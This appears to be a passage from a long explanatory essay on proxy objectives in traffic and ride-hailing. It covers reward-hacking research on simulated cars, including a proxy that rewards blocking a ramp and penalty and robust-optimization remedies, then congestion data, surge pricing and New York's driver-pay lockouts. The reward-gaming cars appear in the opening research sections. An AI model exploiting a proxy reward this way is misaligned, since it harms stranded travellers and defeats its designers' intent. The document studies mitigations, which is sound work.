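If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy is certain to be better than the reference. The theorem applies only if the new policy avoids situations that never occur under the reference policy, since ordinary driving provides no information about those.

The condition for the guarantee is hard to meet with a weak proxy. The proxy gain, measured in standard deviations, cannot exceed √χ². At a correlation of 0.6, a policy must achieve more than 80 percent of that maximum before the theorem guarantees any improvement. At 0.3, it must achieve more than 95 percent.

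In practice the method did much better than its guarantee. These are the median scores from five training runs on the merge, in thousands, with scores closer to zero meaning shorter commutes:

| What guided the driving | True score |
|---|---|
| Average speed alone | −57.38 |
| Human-like reference policy | −2.28 |
| Average speed with the best penalty | −1.15 |
| The true objective | −0.93 |

With the penalty, training on the faulty proxy improved on human-like driving by 84 percent as much as training on the true objective did. The result depended heavily on λ. At 0.00001 the score was −54.35, almost as bad as with no penalty, and the best score came at 0.00004. Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best setting by looking at the true score, which an operator with only the proxy could not do. But the formula never gives a λ above σ̃, which was 0.0002 here, and even at that most cautious setting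 the score was −1.85, better than human-like driving.

A simpler penalty compares only the actions the two policies choose in each situation, not the situations they end up in. It did nearly as well in traffic, at −1.29, but brought little or no improvement over the reference policy in the insulin and pandemic simulations. Small changes in each action can add up to a very different outcome, as when a car brakes slightly harder at every step until it stops.

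### Training against the worst plausible goal

The penalty treats a departure from ordinary driving the same way whether or not the proxy explains it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every true reward that has a correlation of *r* with the proxy under the reference policy. They train for the worst of them:

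max over π of [ min over R of J(π, R) ]

In effect, an opponent sees the policy and then picks the true goal that makes it look worst. This sounds impossible to compute, but Liu and colleagues found an exact solution. Let P be the proxy, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. On the same scale, any candidate true reward equals *r* times P plus √(1 − r²) times a part uncorrelated with P. The opponent controls only the uncorrelated part, and does the most damage by making it low in the situations that the new policy enters more often than the reference policy does. The worst case is then

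r · E[P] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E[P]²)

where E[P] is the new policy's average proxy score. The last square root works like Pythagoras' theorem. It takes the total change in driving and removes the part that the proxy accounts for.

In the blocking example, the total change is 5 and the proxy gain is 3, which leaves √(25 − 9) = 4. With a correlation of 0.6, the worst case is 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.4. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem gives a looser limit of (3 − 4) / 0.6, or about −1.67. Both expressions become positive when the proxy gain passes 4, so the newer formula guarantees improvement for exactly the same policies as the older one. But it changes how training ranks policies and gives a more accurate figure for how badly each could turn out.

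Liu and colleagues also offer a version for designers who know roughly what the true goal contains. It assumes the goal is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap to the car ahead, and lets the opponent choose only the weights. This rules out bizarre goals, and the designer can see from the opponent's weights which features leave the policy most vulnerable.

In Liu and colleagues' traffic test, the proxy combined speed, acceleration and gap with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1, and the true objective replaced speed with commute time. They trained at a correlation of 0.3, which they chose for its worst-case score without looking at the score on the true objective. Both versions of their method, the general one and the weighted-sum one, had better worst-case scores than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. They then drew 1,000 possible true objectives at each of several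 correlation levels. The general version had the highest average score and the smallest spread over a wide range of levels, while the weighted-sum version did best at about 0.3.

Liu and colleagues describe their policies only as competitive with the older method on the true objective. The benefit is therefore mostly protection in case the goal turns out to be something else. The worst-case scores also leave out runs that enter situations the reference policy never visits, and they report those runs separately. A policy could do the most unexpected harm in those situations.

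### Describing the goal in words

All these remedies keep the faulty proxy and limit its effects. A designer could also try to write a better proxy. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses a language model to do this from a written description, without running any traffic.

In this method, one copy of the model plays a person with a stake in the outcome and another plays a facilitator. The two discuss the task and agree on a short list of measurable features, which they write as code. The program then generates pairs of outcomes, such as faster traffic with smaller gaps and slower traffic with larger ones. A language model given the description picks the better outcome in each pair, and the program finds feature weights that fit these choices.

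Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scored the resulting rewards by how closely they ranked 500 simulated runs in the same order as a target reward. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse. They compared their method with simply asking a language model to write the reward:

| Traffic target | Description | New method | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, safe gaps and smooth driving | Realistic | −0.03 | 0.27 |
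| Speed, safe gaps and smooth driving | Based on the target's code | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Average speed alone | Realistic | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Average speed alone | Based on the target's code | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The method clearly beat direct requests in most of the insulin and pandemic comparisons, but not in the traffic comparisons. When the target involved tradeoffs, neither approach came close to it, even with a description more detailed than a person could be expected to write.

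The near-perfect scores are for average speed, the same proxy that led Pan and colleagues' networks to block the ramp. The other target has a similar weakness. It combines speed, acceleration and gap with the same weights as the proxy in Liu and colleagues' test, and has no term for commute time. A high score in this study shows that the software produced the reward someone described, but not whether that description was good. The study also didn't train any cars on the new rewards, so it doesn't show how cars trained on them would drive.

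### From the simulator to real fleets

The experiment shows that a reasonable-sounding average can reward leaving someone stranded, and that tests on a smaller network may not reveal this. It can't show how often real companies make such mistakes, because Pan and colleagues built the flaw into their proxy on purpose.

The simulated passengers also cannot complain. If a real robotaxi stopped on a ramp for good, its passenger would call the company within minutes. A failure that nobody reports seems more likely to last. For example, a rider in an awkward location might not be offered a car and close the app, and an average over completed trips would improve each time this happened.

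Most dispatch systems have fewer options than the simulated cars, but the warning about network size applies more to them now that companies are replacing hand-written formulas with large networks. DiDi's GenMatch is one such network, although learning from past matches probably keeps it fairly close to the company's earlier behavior, as a reference policy would.

For a fleet, the obvious reference policy is the dispatch system already in use. To set the penalty by the formula, the operator would need to estimate the correlation between the proxy and the true goal, which requires deciding whose goal it is and measuring it at least some of the time. The guarantee covers only improvement over the reference policy. If the current system already leaves outlying riders waiting 25 minutes, a penalty for departing from it would also discourage the software from sending them more cars.

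## Empty driving and road congestion

The simulated cars stopped on the highway ramp were counted in the average they distorted, but a real fleet's objective leaves out most of the people the fleet delays. These people are in buses, delivery vans and private cars, and some of the vehicles ahead of them are taxis without passengers.

### Why quick pickups need spare cars

A rider gets a quick pickup only when an idle car is close by. If idle cars sit at random points around a city, the average distance to the nearest one shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many idle cars. A company that competes on pickup time therefore has a reason to keep many idle cars on the road, and each minute it saves takes more additional cars than the last.

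Robotaxi companies in California report their mileage to the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) in three parts: waiting for a request or repositioning, driving to a pickup, and carrying a passenger. The first two make up the empty miles, also called deadheading. They partly trade off against each other, because having more cars waiting around the city shortens the drive to each pickup.

Arielle Fleisher, who works on policy at the robotaxi company Waymo, argues in Streetsblog USA (2026) that the company wants fewer empty miles as much as cities do. Waymo pays for the energy, wear and risk of every mile, whereas Uber and Lyft leave those costs to their drivers, who also aren't paid for their time on empty miles. That's a fair point, but Waymo doesn't pay for the delay to other road users. Suppose one more empty mile costs the operator 50 cents and earns it 70 cents through faster pickups,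 while the delay to other road users is worth 40 cents. The operator gains 20 cents and drives the mile, although everyone together loses 20 cents. The software has done its job by the company's standard but has made a scope error by the city's.

On a busy street, the delay a car causes others can equal its own travel time, as it did for the hundred drivers crossing a town.

### San Francisco before and after ride-hailing

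Erhardt, Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*, measured how ride-hailing affected San Francisco's traffic between 2010 and 2016. They had no trip records from the companies, so they used the positions of available cars, broadcast by two ride-hailing apps and recorded every five seconds for six weeks in fall 2016. A car vanished from the data when its driver accepted a ride and reappeared after the dropoff, so they could infer a trip between the two points.

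Erhardt and colleagues also needed to know what 2016 would have looked like without ride-hailing. They used San Francisco's travel model, SF-CHAMP, which predicts traffic on every street from population, jobs, roads and transit. Because the model was calibrated to 2010, when ride-hailing was negligible, giving it the inputs for 2016 produced a prediction of 2016 traffic without ride-hailing. They compared this prediction with speeds recorded by GPS on about 1,450 stretches of road at up to five times of day, and estimated how much of the difference was associated with ride-hailing activity on each stretch.

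| Change from 2010 to 2016 | Without ride-hailing | With ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | +7% | +13% |
| Average speed | −4% | −13% |
| Hours of delay | +22% | +62% |

In the 2016 figures, ride-hailing added about 5 percent to miles driven but 33 percent to hours of delay. Its cars were mostly downtown, and an extra car delays traffic far more on a crowded street than on an open one. Each ride-hailing car replaced only about 0.3 of another car. Stops also added delay. A passenger needs about a minute to get in or out, but on major streets each stop disrupted the curb lane for an average of 145 seconds because traffic took time to recover.

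The 62 percent figure does not measure empty driving. Only about 20 percent of ride-hailing miles in San Francisco were out of service, compared with about half in New York. The San Francisco figure probably leaves out most driving to pickups, because cars disappeared from the data once a driver accepted a ride. Much of the added traffic came from trips by passengers who would otherwise have walked, cycled, taken transit or stayed home. Surveys in several places found that such trips made up 43 to 61 percent of ride-hailing trips.

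Uber's representatives suggested that delivery trucks or tourists had caused the slowdown. Erhardt and colleagues calculated that tourism could have added at most 1 percent to trips within the city. They had no data to test the delivery explanation, but to explain the slowdown, any other cause would have to be strongest on the same streets and at the same hours as ride-hailing.

*TNCs and Congestion* (2018), a report by the city's transportation authority (SFCTA), attributes 51 percent of the increase in delay to ride-hailing, while Erhardt's 2019 figures imply 64 percent. The authority's deputy director was one of Erhardt's coauthors. The authority found the largest effect in the financial district and little effect in the west and south of the city.

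### Why other studies disagree

Some studies find that ride-hailing reduces congestion. Li, Hong and Zhang, for example, compared American urban areas before and after Uber arrived and concluded that congestion fell significantly. Erhardt and colleagues object that this method uses one annual figure for each metropolitan area, which can mask congestion downtown. It also records only whether Uber was present, not how many trips it served.

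Studies still disagree about how ride-hailing affects travel time. Hall (2026), in *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation*, describes a meta-analysis by Cairncross and colleagues in which estimates range from a 4.5 percent fall to a 29 percent rise. The average is close to zero and not statistically significant, but it is a poor guide to any one city. Hall expects the true effect to differ between cities such as San Francisco and Phoenix, because they differ in density, parking costs and transit.

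The studies also use different methods. Surveys ask passengers how they would have made today's trip without ride-hailing, but Hall points out that the answers can mislead. Someone who sold her car because she could always call an Uber would answer "by transit". Without ride-hailing she would have kept the car and driven, so her ride looks like added traffic even though ride-hailing may have reduced traffic over the years. Erhardt and colleagues checked for this and found no meaningful change in car ownership in San Francisco, with 1.08 cars per household in 2010 and 1.10 in 2016. Most studies cover only the first few years of ride-hailing, and people may take longer than that to give up a car.

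Simulations in which ride-hailing relieves congestion usually assume that everyone shares rides and a central planner assigns them. Waymo has central control, but its cars carry only about 1.4 passengers per trip.

### Robotaxi mileage in California

One company controls every car in a robotaxi fleet, so it should be able to avoid a lot of empty driving. Smith reports in *Why, Robot* (2026) that industry insiders had assured the transportation writer David Zipper that empty driving would fall to very low levels.

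*Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analyzed the 86.3 million miles that Waymo drove in California from August 2023 to December 2025. The cars carried a passenger for 53.6 percent of those miles. The share started at 36 percent and leveled off at 55 to 57 percent from mid-2025, which is roughly what earlier research found for Uber and Lyft. Empty miles per trip fell from 5.1 to 2.8, but nearly all of that fall came in the first four months. Based on monthly filings tabulated by Platform Aeronaut, an unofficial tracker, the figure works out to 2.9 in December 2023 and between 2.6 and 3.5 in every month from then until June 2026.

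According to CPUC data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 percent in the second. Total mileage rose 18 percent to 33.3 million while rides fell 3 percent, and miles with no ride assigned rose 50 percent.

The changes are easier to see in miles per completed ride. The first three rows below use Platform Aeronaut's totals, which omit some redacted values for 2026. The last row is derived from Hubbard's figures.

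| Quarter | Waiting or repositioning, miles per ride | Driving to pickup, miles per ride | With passenger, miles per ride | Share of miles without a passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 1.62 | 1.11 | 2.74 | 50% |
| Early 2025 | 2.32 | 0.76 | 3.10 | 50% |
| Spring 2026 | 1.75 | 0.99 | 3.93 | 41% |
| Summer 2026 | about 2.7 | about 1.2 | 4.25 | 48% |

Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the share of miles that Waymo's cars drove empty fell from 50 to 41 percent. The share fell because rides got longer, while each ride still came with about 2.7 empty miles. A city that judged Waymo by this percentage would be using the wrong measure, since the company could lower it by serving longer trips without reducing empty driving.

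From early 2024 to early 2025, drives to the pickup got shorter while waiting and repositioning grew. This is consistent with a fleet using more spare cars to make pickups quicker, although Waymo also expanded into Los Angeles in that period.

Hubbard suggests three possible causes for the jump in summer 2026. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, which was weak in July and August. Waymo may have been using cars to prepare new territory, as the area in its filings grew from five counties to 18. Or the cars may have been poorly distributed after freeway service was paused for more than two months. Abdelhalim told Smith that robotaxis also have to drive out from depots, while human drivers start from homes scattered across the area.

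The dispatch objective could also be a cause. Miles with no ride assigned would also rise if Waymo gave quick pickups more weight or sent cars toward riders who never appeared. The drives to pickups got longer too, which one would not expect if Waymo had only added spare cars to shorten them. But a larger service area could also lengthen those drives and hide the effect of the spare cars.

The public data are not enough to tell these explanations apart. An outsider would need to know where each car was waiting and why the software had sent it there. Waymo's quarterly reports give monthly totals, but the company claims confidentiality for other parts, including the number of trips in each neighborhood. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* page lists those claims as still under review, for reports going back years.

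Waymo may not have wanted the extra miles either. Its staff helped cars remotely about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters, so empty driving takes up their time too. If the software sent out more cars than were worth sending, it failed by Waymo's own standard.

How much the cars would drive empty in other cities is also disputed. A July 2026 report by Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans, covered by Streetsblog NYC (2026), found 0.71 empty miles per passenger mile for Waymo in California and 0.49 for ride-hailing in New York. Fleisher calls the comparison a false equivalence, because cars in a denser city travel less between passengers. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* predicts more empty driving in New York, because the city has so little parking that waiting cars would have to keep moving. Both effects are plausible, and only a trial in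 New York would show which is larger.

### The wild goose chase

A fleet can also have too few idle cars. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017) study the effects in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, using data from Uber, where Knoepfle worked. The economist Richard Arnott had described the problem in 1996.

In a hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, each ride takes 15 minutes once the passenger is aboard, and the pickup time in minutes is 20 divided by the square root of the number of idle cars.

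| Idle cars | Pickup time | Rides completed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.5 minutes | 123 |
| 25 | 4 minutes | 237 |
| 16 | 5 minutes | 252 |
| 9 | 6.7 minutes | 252 |
| 4 | 10 minutes | 230 |
| 1 | 20 minutes | 170 |

Reducing the number of idle cars from 64 to 16 doubles the number of rides, because more cars are working and pickups are still short. Below about 12 idle cars, putting more cars to work reduces the number of rides, because the longer drives to pickups take up more time than the extra cars provide.

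Now suppose riders request 270 trips an hour and the system accepts them all. The fleet can complete at most about 254, so cars leave the idle pool faster than they return. With four idle cars left, it completes only 230 trips an hour, so the pool drains even faster. With one left, it completes 170, and each car spends 20 of every 35 minutes driving to a pickup. If requests then dropped to 200 an hour, which the fleet could easily have served before, the idle pool would not recover, because the fleet would still be completing only 170.

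In a 2018 version of the paper, Castillo and colleagues add that time wasted on pickups lowers drivers' earnings, so some drivers leave, which shrinks the fleet and makes the spiral worse.

A system that aimed to keep as few cars idle as possible would lead the fleet into this state and score 99 percent on that measure. Having some empty cars waiting is therefore useful even to riders, and a city that tried to eliminate this waiting could end up with more empty driving to pickups and fewer completed trips.

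### Surge pricing and dispatch limits

Surge pricing raises fares when demand is high, so fewer people request cars. If a higher fare cut requests in the example from 270 to 240 an hour, the fleet could serve all 240 instead of falling to 170 rides. Castillo and colleagues argue that a ban on surge pricing would probably lead companies to charge high prices all the time. Hall cites a later estimate by Castillo that surge pricing raises riders' total benefit by 3.57 percent of gross revenue. This figure is also a total across riders, and those who drop out are the ones least willing or able to pay.

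A company could instead refuse to send a car more than a certain distance. In the example, limiting pickups to 6.7 minutes would keep at least nine cars idle and prevent the chase. But riders far from any car would be refused, even though they might have paid more to get one. *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing*, the journal version of Castillo and colleagues' study, finds that some changes to matching prevent the chase but that surge pricing performs better.

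The simulation in *Optimizing Pricing, Repositioning, En-Route Time, and Idle Time in Ride-Hailing Systems* (2021) did not support the claim that surge pricing solves the problem. The paper proposes combining the two corrections, using a series of distance limits to separate riders by how long a car would take to reach them. *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (2025) tests a limit that the software recalculates whenever a rider requests a car or a driver becomes free. In a simulation where riders gave up after ten minutes on average, this limit performed close to the best of all the cases tried.

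Robotaxi operators can leave cars idle more freely than platforms with human drivers, who may log off if they wait too long. *Dispatching and Pricing in Two-Sided Spatial Queues* (2025) models a fixed fleet whose operator may choose to leave cars idle while riders wait, in case a closer match appears. According to the paper, companies often do this when pickups are long.

All these corrections protect trips, earnings or waiting times inside the system. Any reduction in traffic is a side effect. A better-run fleet might attract more riders and put more cars on the road.

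### Charges and cruising caps

Cities and states can instead charge for the missing cost. Hall cites a count of 51 taxes on ride-hailing in the United States, about three quarters of which are charged per ride. Most are flat, so the tax is the same for a trip through an empty suburb at midnight as for one downtown at rush hour. Studies find that passengers pay most of the tax. Residents of minority neighborhoods pay a disproportionate share because they tend to have fewer transit alternatives.

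A charge per ride also doesn't apply to empty miles, so the fleet operator pays the same charge whether a car parks or circles for half an hour before its next passenger.

A cruising cap limits empty driving by requiring companies to keep their cars occupied for a minimum share of the time. New York City adopted one in 2019, but a state judge struck it down that December, before the companies had to meet its targets, so it left no evidence of how such a cap works. A model by Zhang and Nie, which Hall describes, suggests that a cap could backfire because empty time is only a proxy for congestion. The easiest way for a company to fill its cars is to cut fares in the crowded center, where riders are plentiful. That attracts more trips, so traffic gets worse even as empty cruising falls. In the same model, a fee on solo rides reduced congestion modestly and encouraged sharing.

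New York's congestion toll, which began in 2025, charges private cars $9 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan during the day. Ride-hailing trips pay $1.50 and taxi trips 75 cents. The transit agency chose these rates so that a ride-hailing car making six trips a day, or a taxi making twelve, would also pay about $9. According to Hall, Ostrovsky and Yang object that a vehicle should pay for the traffic it causes. Private cars account for a third of the miles driven in the zone, so the other two thirds of the driving is charged very little. When some private cars stay away and traffic speeds up, more people choose ride-hailing, and those trips fill part of the freed space. Their argument supports a uniform charge per mile, which would also cover empty miles.

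Fleisher calls the toll a resounding success. Streetsblog NYC's *HEAVY TRAFFIC* (2025) covers a report in which Open Plans found that total driving across the city was still rising and warned that this undermines the toll. Both could be right, since the toll applies to only a small part of the city.

### Where an empty car can wait

Parking rules may matter more for robotaxis than trip taxes because parked cars add no miles. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Irvine simulated a fleet of about 1,700 robotaxis in San Francisco. According to Fleisher, empty miles fell by more than 60 percent when the cars could wait at the curb. Another Streetsblog NYC article (2026) cites a study in which keeping robotaxis away from the curb raised total daily mileage by nearly 60 percent.

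Kucera (2026) points out in *San Francisco Should Not Give Free Curb Space to Waymo* that Waymo funded the Berkeley and Irvine study. He also questions its comparison, because the 60 percent is the difference between letting robotaxis wait at the curb and banning them from doing so, and San Francisco has no such ban. Robotaxis may already use any legal space if they follow the parking rules and pay the fees. The study therefore shows how much harm a ban could do, not how much a new permit would help.

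Waymo says it already prefers off-street lots and limits itself to one waiting car per side of a block. It wants cities to set formal standards for waiting at the curb. Kucera would rather charge operators for the space. He thinks this would still reduce empty driving, because a modest fee probably costs an operator less than keeping a car moving.

A parking fee can add to traffic if it exceeds the cost of driving slowly. *The autonomous vehicle parking problem* (Millard-Ball, 2019) examines how driverless cars could avoid parking charges, including by cruising. If an hour at the curb cost $4 and an hour of slow driving cost $2, software that minimized the operator's costs would keep the car moving. A large enough charge on empty miles would remove that incentive.

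San Francisco can't limit the number of robotaxis on its streets. California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Public Utilities Commission decide how large the fleets may be and where they may drive.

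## Drivers' unpaid waiting time and New York's pay formula

Uber and Lyft pay drivers by the trip, so an objective built from completed trips and short pickups includes no cost for drivers' waiting time. In 2019 New York City began making the companies pay for that time indirectly through a pay formula, which they found a way to exploit.

### Who pays for quick pickups

The hypothetical fleet from the wild goose chase example keeps its 15-minute rides and pickup formula here, but the number of drivers can vary. Riders take 240 trips an hour, and the platform pays drivers $15 per trip.

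| | Smaller fleet | Larger fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers waiting | 25 | 100 |
| Drivers on the way to a pickup | 16 | 8 |
| Drivers with a passenger | 60 | 60 |
| All drivers | 101 | 168 |
| Pickup time | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Average pay per driver | $35.64 an hour | $21.43 an hour |

The platform pays $3,600 an hour either way, and with the larger fleet riders get cars twice as fast. But the 67 extra drivers together spend 67 hours to save riders 8 hours of waiting. If the platform had to pay $15 for each of those driver hours, saving riders an hour of waiting would cost it about $126, and it would probably use fewer drivers.

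Drivers can quit when their pay falls, which somewhat limits how low it can go, but a driver with a car loan can't quit easily. The economists James Parrott and Michael Reich studied New York's drivers for the city in 2018. According to the summary in the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's 2023 *Notice of Promulgation*, they found that 80 percent of drivers had acquired their vehicle to enter the industry and 85 percent earned less than the equivalent of a $15 minimum wage. Median hourly earnings had fallen from $25.78 to $22.90 in about a year. Leaving out drivers' waiting time is a scope error by the drivers' standard but not by the company's.

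### Dividing pay by the utilization rate

The Taxi and Limousine Commission, which regulates taxis and ride-hailing in the city, introduced a minimum payment for each trip in February 2019:

minimum pay = (rate per mile × miles + rate per minute × minutes) / utilization rate

The utilization rate is the share of drivers' logged-in time spent with a passenger aboard, so waiting for a request and driving to a pickup both lower it. If drivers are logged in for two million hours and carry passengers for one million, the rate is 50 percent, and a trip that would pay $20 at a rate of 100 percent must pay $40.

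The original rates were 63.1 cents a mile, to cover the cost of the car, and 28.7 cents a minute, to provide take-home pay of $17.22 an hour. The $17.22 was the $15 minimum wage plus allowances for payroll tax and paid time off. The commission set the utilization rate at 58 percent, so a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes paid at least (4.73 + 8.61) / 0.58 = $23.

Dividing the per-minute rate by the utilization rate compensates drivers for waiting. If drivers have a passenger for a share *U* of each hour, they earn 60 × *U* × 0.287 / *U* = $17.22 an hour, whatever *U* is. This holds for drivers as a group, but some wait much longer than others.

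The formula also gave companies a reason not to hire too many drivers, since every extra hour of waiting would eventually raise the price of all their trips. The commission says this was the main outcome Parrott and Reich intended. They also expected companies to line up a driver's next ride before the current one ended and to promote shared rides, but shared rides fell by about 95 percent after the rule took effect.

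### Locking out drivers to look efficient

The city used the utilization rate as a proxy for how well a company uses its drivers' time, but it is the wrong measure because a company can raise it without giving anyone more work. Suppose drivers carry passengers for one million hours and are logged in for 1.876 million, which gives a rate of 53.3 percent. If the company blocks drivers from logging in until the total falls to 1.724 million hours, the rate rises to 58 percent with no extra trips. A driver who sits in a parked car until the app lets her back in is still waiting, but the formula no longer counts her time.

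Drivers call this a lockout. Companies used lockouts in 2019 and again in 2024, after a rule change had made lockouts more profitable. The commission had planned to give each company its own utilization rate after a year, but it suspended the calculation during the pandemic. In 2023 it decided to keep crediting both companies with 58 percent as long as the industry's actual rate for the year was at least 53 percent. If the actual rate fell below 53 percent, that rate would apply to every trip the following year. The commission had first proposed a threshold of 56 percent but lowered it to 53 to discourage lockouts.

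The lower threshold gave companies more room, but falling just below it still carried a large penalty. Glynn (2025), in *High-Volume Minimum Driver Pay Proposed Rules*, puts the minimum for the 7.5-mile trip under the 2024 rates at $27.69. At a utilization rate of 52 percent instead of 58, the same trip would have paid $30.89, or 11.5 percent more. The companies had to remove only 1.9 percent of logged-in time to get from 52 back to 53 percent.

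The rate began to fall below 53 percent in 2024, the commission's chair, David Do, told the City Council in testimony transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *Driver lockouts and proposed rule changes*. Uber started locking drivers out in May, and Lyft followed. The companies first suggested that lockouts happened when few riders wanted cars, but a Bloomberg investigation found them at virtually all hours, according to TTNews' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*. Audacy's *Uber, Lyft strike NYC deal to scale back driver lockouts* reports that some drivers said their pay had fallen by as much as half. More than 2,000 drivers marched on Uber's New York headquarters in July.

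The NYC Comptroller warned that the inflated utilization rate could cost drivers over $1 billion a year. That estimate seems high, because Uber and Lyft completed about 239 million trips in 2024, so the loss would be more than $4 a trip. For drivers to lose that much, the true rate would have to be close to 50 percent, even if every trip were as long as the commission's example.

Sharing one utilization rate across the industry made the problem worse. A driver whom Uber locks out can log in to Lyft, which lowers Lyft's utilization and gives Lyft a reason to lock drivers out too. Uber complained to City Limits that it was paying for Lyft's low utilization. The city brokered an agreement in July 2024. Uber would end its lockouts by early September if Lyft kept its own rate at 50 percent or more, and Lyft would "minimize lockouts", according to City Limits. Both agreed to stop adding drivers.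 But locking drivers out was the quickest way for Lyft to reach its target. News 12 New York reported that Uber had stopped its lockouts in September but Lyft had not.

In *Testimony of Chair and Commissioner David Do* (2024), Do said that the companies had defied the intention of the rules by adding drivers and then locking them out to avoid paying more. Uber replies that the city foresaw the lockouts, citing a 2022 presentation in which commission staff expected companies to limit access, and two pages of Parrott and Reich's study. The passage that the commission quotes from those pages suggests limiting the entry of new drivers and does not mention logging off drivers already working. Still, the commission can't have been very surprised by the lockouts, since it had them in mind when it set the threshold.

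### The 2025 rule

The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission rewrote the formula in June 2025. Its *Notice of Promulgation* sets two utilization rates. The per-minute rate is now divided by 53.3 percent, the share of drivers' time spent with a passenger, and the per-mile rate by 68.5 percent, the share of their miles driven with one. The mileage figure is higher because drivers can wait without driving, so they have fewer empty miles to pay for than the old formula assumed. Both figures come from May 2023 to April 2024, the most recent twelve months without lockouts.

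The commission also stopped adjusting the rates automatically to match measured utilization. It will publish utilization but will change the figures in the formula only through a new rulemaking with public comment. The rates will still increase each year with inflation.

Two further provisions deal with lockouts directly:

- A company must give a driver 72 hours' notice before restricting access on a given day.
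- Once a driver has logged in, the company must let the driver keep receiving trips for 16 hours. The period starts again after eight consecutive hours off.

Each violation carries a $500 fine. Companies may still cut off a driver without notice for lacking a license, breaking the rules or refusing too many trips. They may also lock out any number of drivers if they give notice.

The commission describes the result as a 5 percent raise over the 2024 rates. Most of that had already arrived through inflation adjustments in March 2025. The table uses rates from the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Pay Rates* and, for 2026, its NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Industry Notice #26-03* (2026):

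| | March 2025 | August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per mile | $1.414 | $1.241 | $1.283 |
| Per minute | $0.605 | $0.659 | $0.681 |
| 7.5 miles in 30 minutes | $28.76 | $29.08 | $30.05 |
| 15 miles in 30 minutes | $39.36 | $38.39 | $39.68 |

When the new rule took effect on August 1, minimum pay for the commission's example trip rose by about 1 percent. Minimum pay fell for trips averaging more than about 19 miles an hour, because the per-mile rate dropped by 12 percent.

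Fixing the utilization rates removed most of the reason for lockouts and most of the original reason to limit hiring, since making drivers look busier no longer lowers what a company owes. At 53.3 percent utilization, the August per-minute rate averages $21.07 for each logged-in hour, before mileage pay. If companies added drivers until utilization fell to 48 percent, the average would drop to $18.98, and the companies would pay no more per trip until the commission changed the rule. A cap on vehicle licenses limits how many drivers they can add.

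### The companies' objections

In comments collected in the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Proposed Rules* (2025), Uber's main complaint about the per-mile rate was that the commission assumed a car was worthless after five years, although cars from 2019 or earlier had made 41 percent of Uber's trips in 2024. The commission partly accepted this objection and added a trade-in value of $7,200 for gasoline cars and $10,800 for electric ones, which helped lower the overall raise from a proposed 6.1 percent to 5 percent.

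Uber also criticized the survey behind the cost estimates, which had a response rate of about 5 percent. The commission answered that a study Uber had funded reached similar results. The two studies agree closely on fuel and insurance, but the comparison supports the survey least on the cost of buying a car, which the two sides disputed most. The estimate in the commission's study was 28 cents a mile, before the trade-in correction, and the estimate in Uber's was just under 14.

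Uber also accused the commission of picking the months for the new utilization rates after the fact, and asked it to announce any future period in advance. A company needs to plan, but one that knew the dates could lock drivers out during just those months.

Uber said the 72-hour notice could leave riders short of cars, because drivers it had told to stay home might be unavailable when demand jumped. The commission replied that many drivers work full time and have bought or rented cars for the job, so sudden restrictions can do them serious harm. That is a good reason to give notice, but it doesn't show how often riders would go short. Uber also warned that the 16-hour rule would let drivers log in with no intention of taking trips. The exception for drivers who refuse too many trips addresses much of that concern.

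Lyft predicted that higher pay would raise fares, drive away riders and leave too many drivers competing for the remaining trips, so drivers would earn less. The commission said it had heard such warnings for almost seven years and had not seen enough evidence that they came true. It added that companies could instead hire fewer drivers, run more efficiently or keep a smaller share of fares.

### Lockouts, pay and fares since the change

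Lockouts appear to have stopped. Uber said in June 2025 that it did not expect any more, and the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026) describes them in the past tense. The 2025 rule requires companies to send the commission detailed data on lockouts, but the report gives no count.

Uber had kept new drivers on a waitlist since January 2024, but by December 2025 it was admitting people from a list of about 10,000, according to *Uber Opens NYC Driver Waitlist as FHV Trips Rise* (AutoMarketplace, 2025). AutoMarketplace, a trade newsletter, objected that thousands of existing drivers already had too little work. Trips in October 2025 were up 6.4 percent from a year earlier, so Uber may have needed more drivers. The newsletter had earlier put industry utilization for 2025 at 54.8 percent, with Uber at 55.5 percent and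 Lyft at 53.2 percent (AutoMarketplace, 2025). If industry utilization falls as new drivers join, the old problem of unpaid waiting time will have returned.

The evidence on earnings is mildly positive. Median gross earnings were between about $1,100 and $1,400 a week from February 2025 to January 2026, which the commission describes as consistent with levels since 2021, with a modest uptick. *Testimony of Acting Commissioner Evan Hines* (2026) reports a larger increase over a longer period, with full-time drivers' median pay rising from $46 an hour in 2019 to about $61, before taxes and expenses.

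Those hourly figures probably exclude waiting time. The commission's example trip lasts half an hour and paid $23 in 2019, which is exactly $46 per hour with a passenger aboard. At the March 2026 rates, the hourly figure is $60. A driver who has a passenger 53.3 percent of the time would earn about $32 per logged-in hour at those rates, before paying for the car. The inflation index used in the formula rose by roughly 25 percent between 2019 and 2025, so most of the 33 percent increase only kept up with prices.

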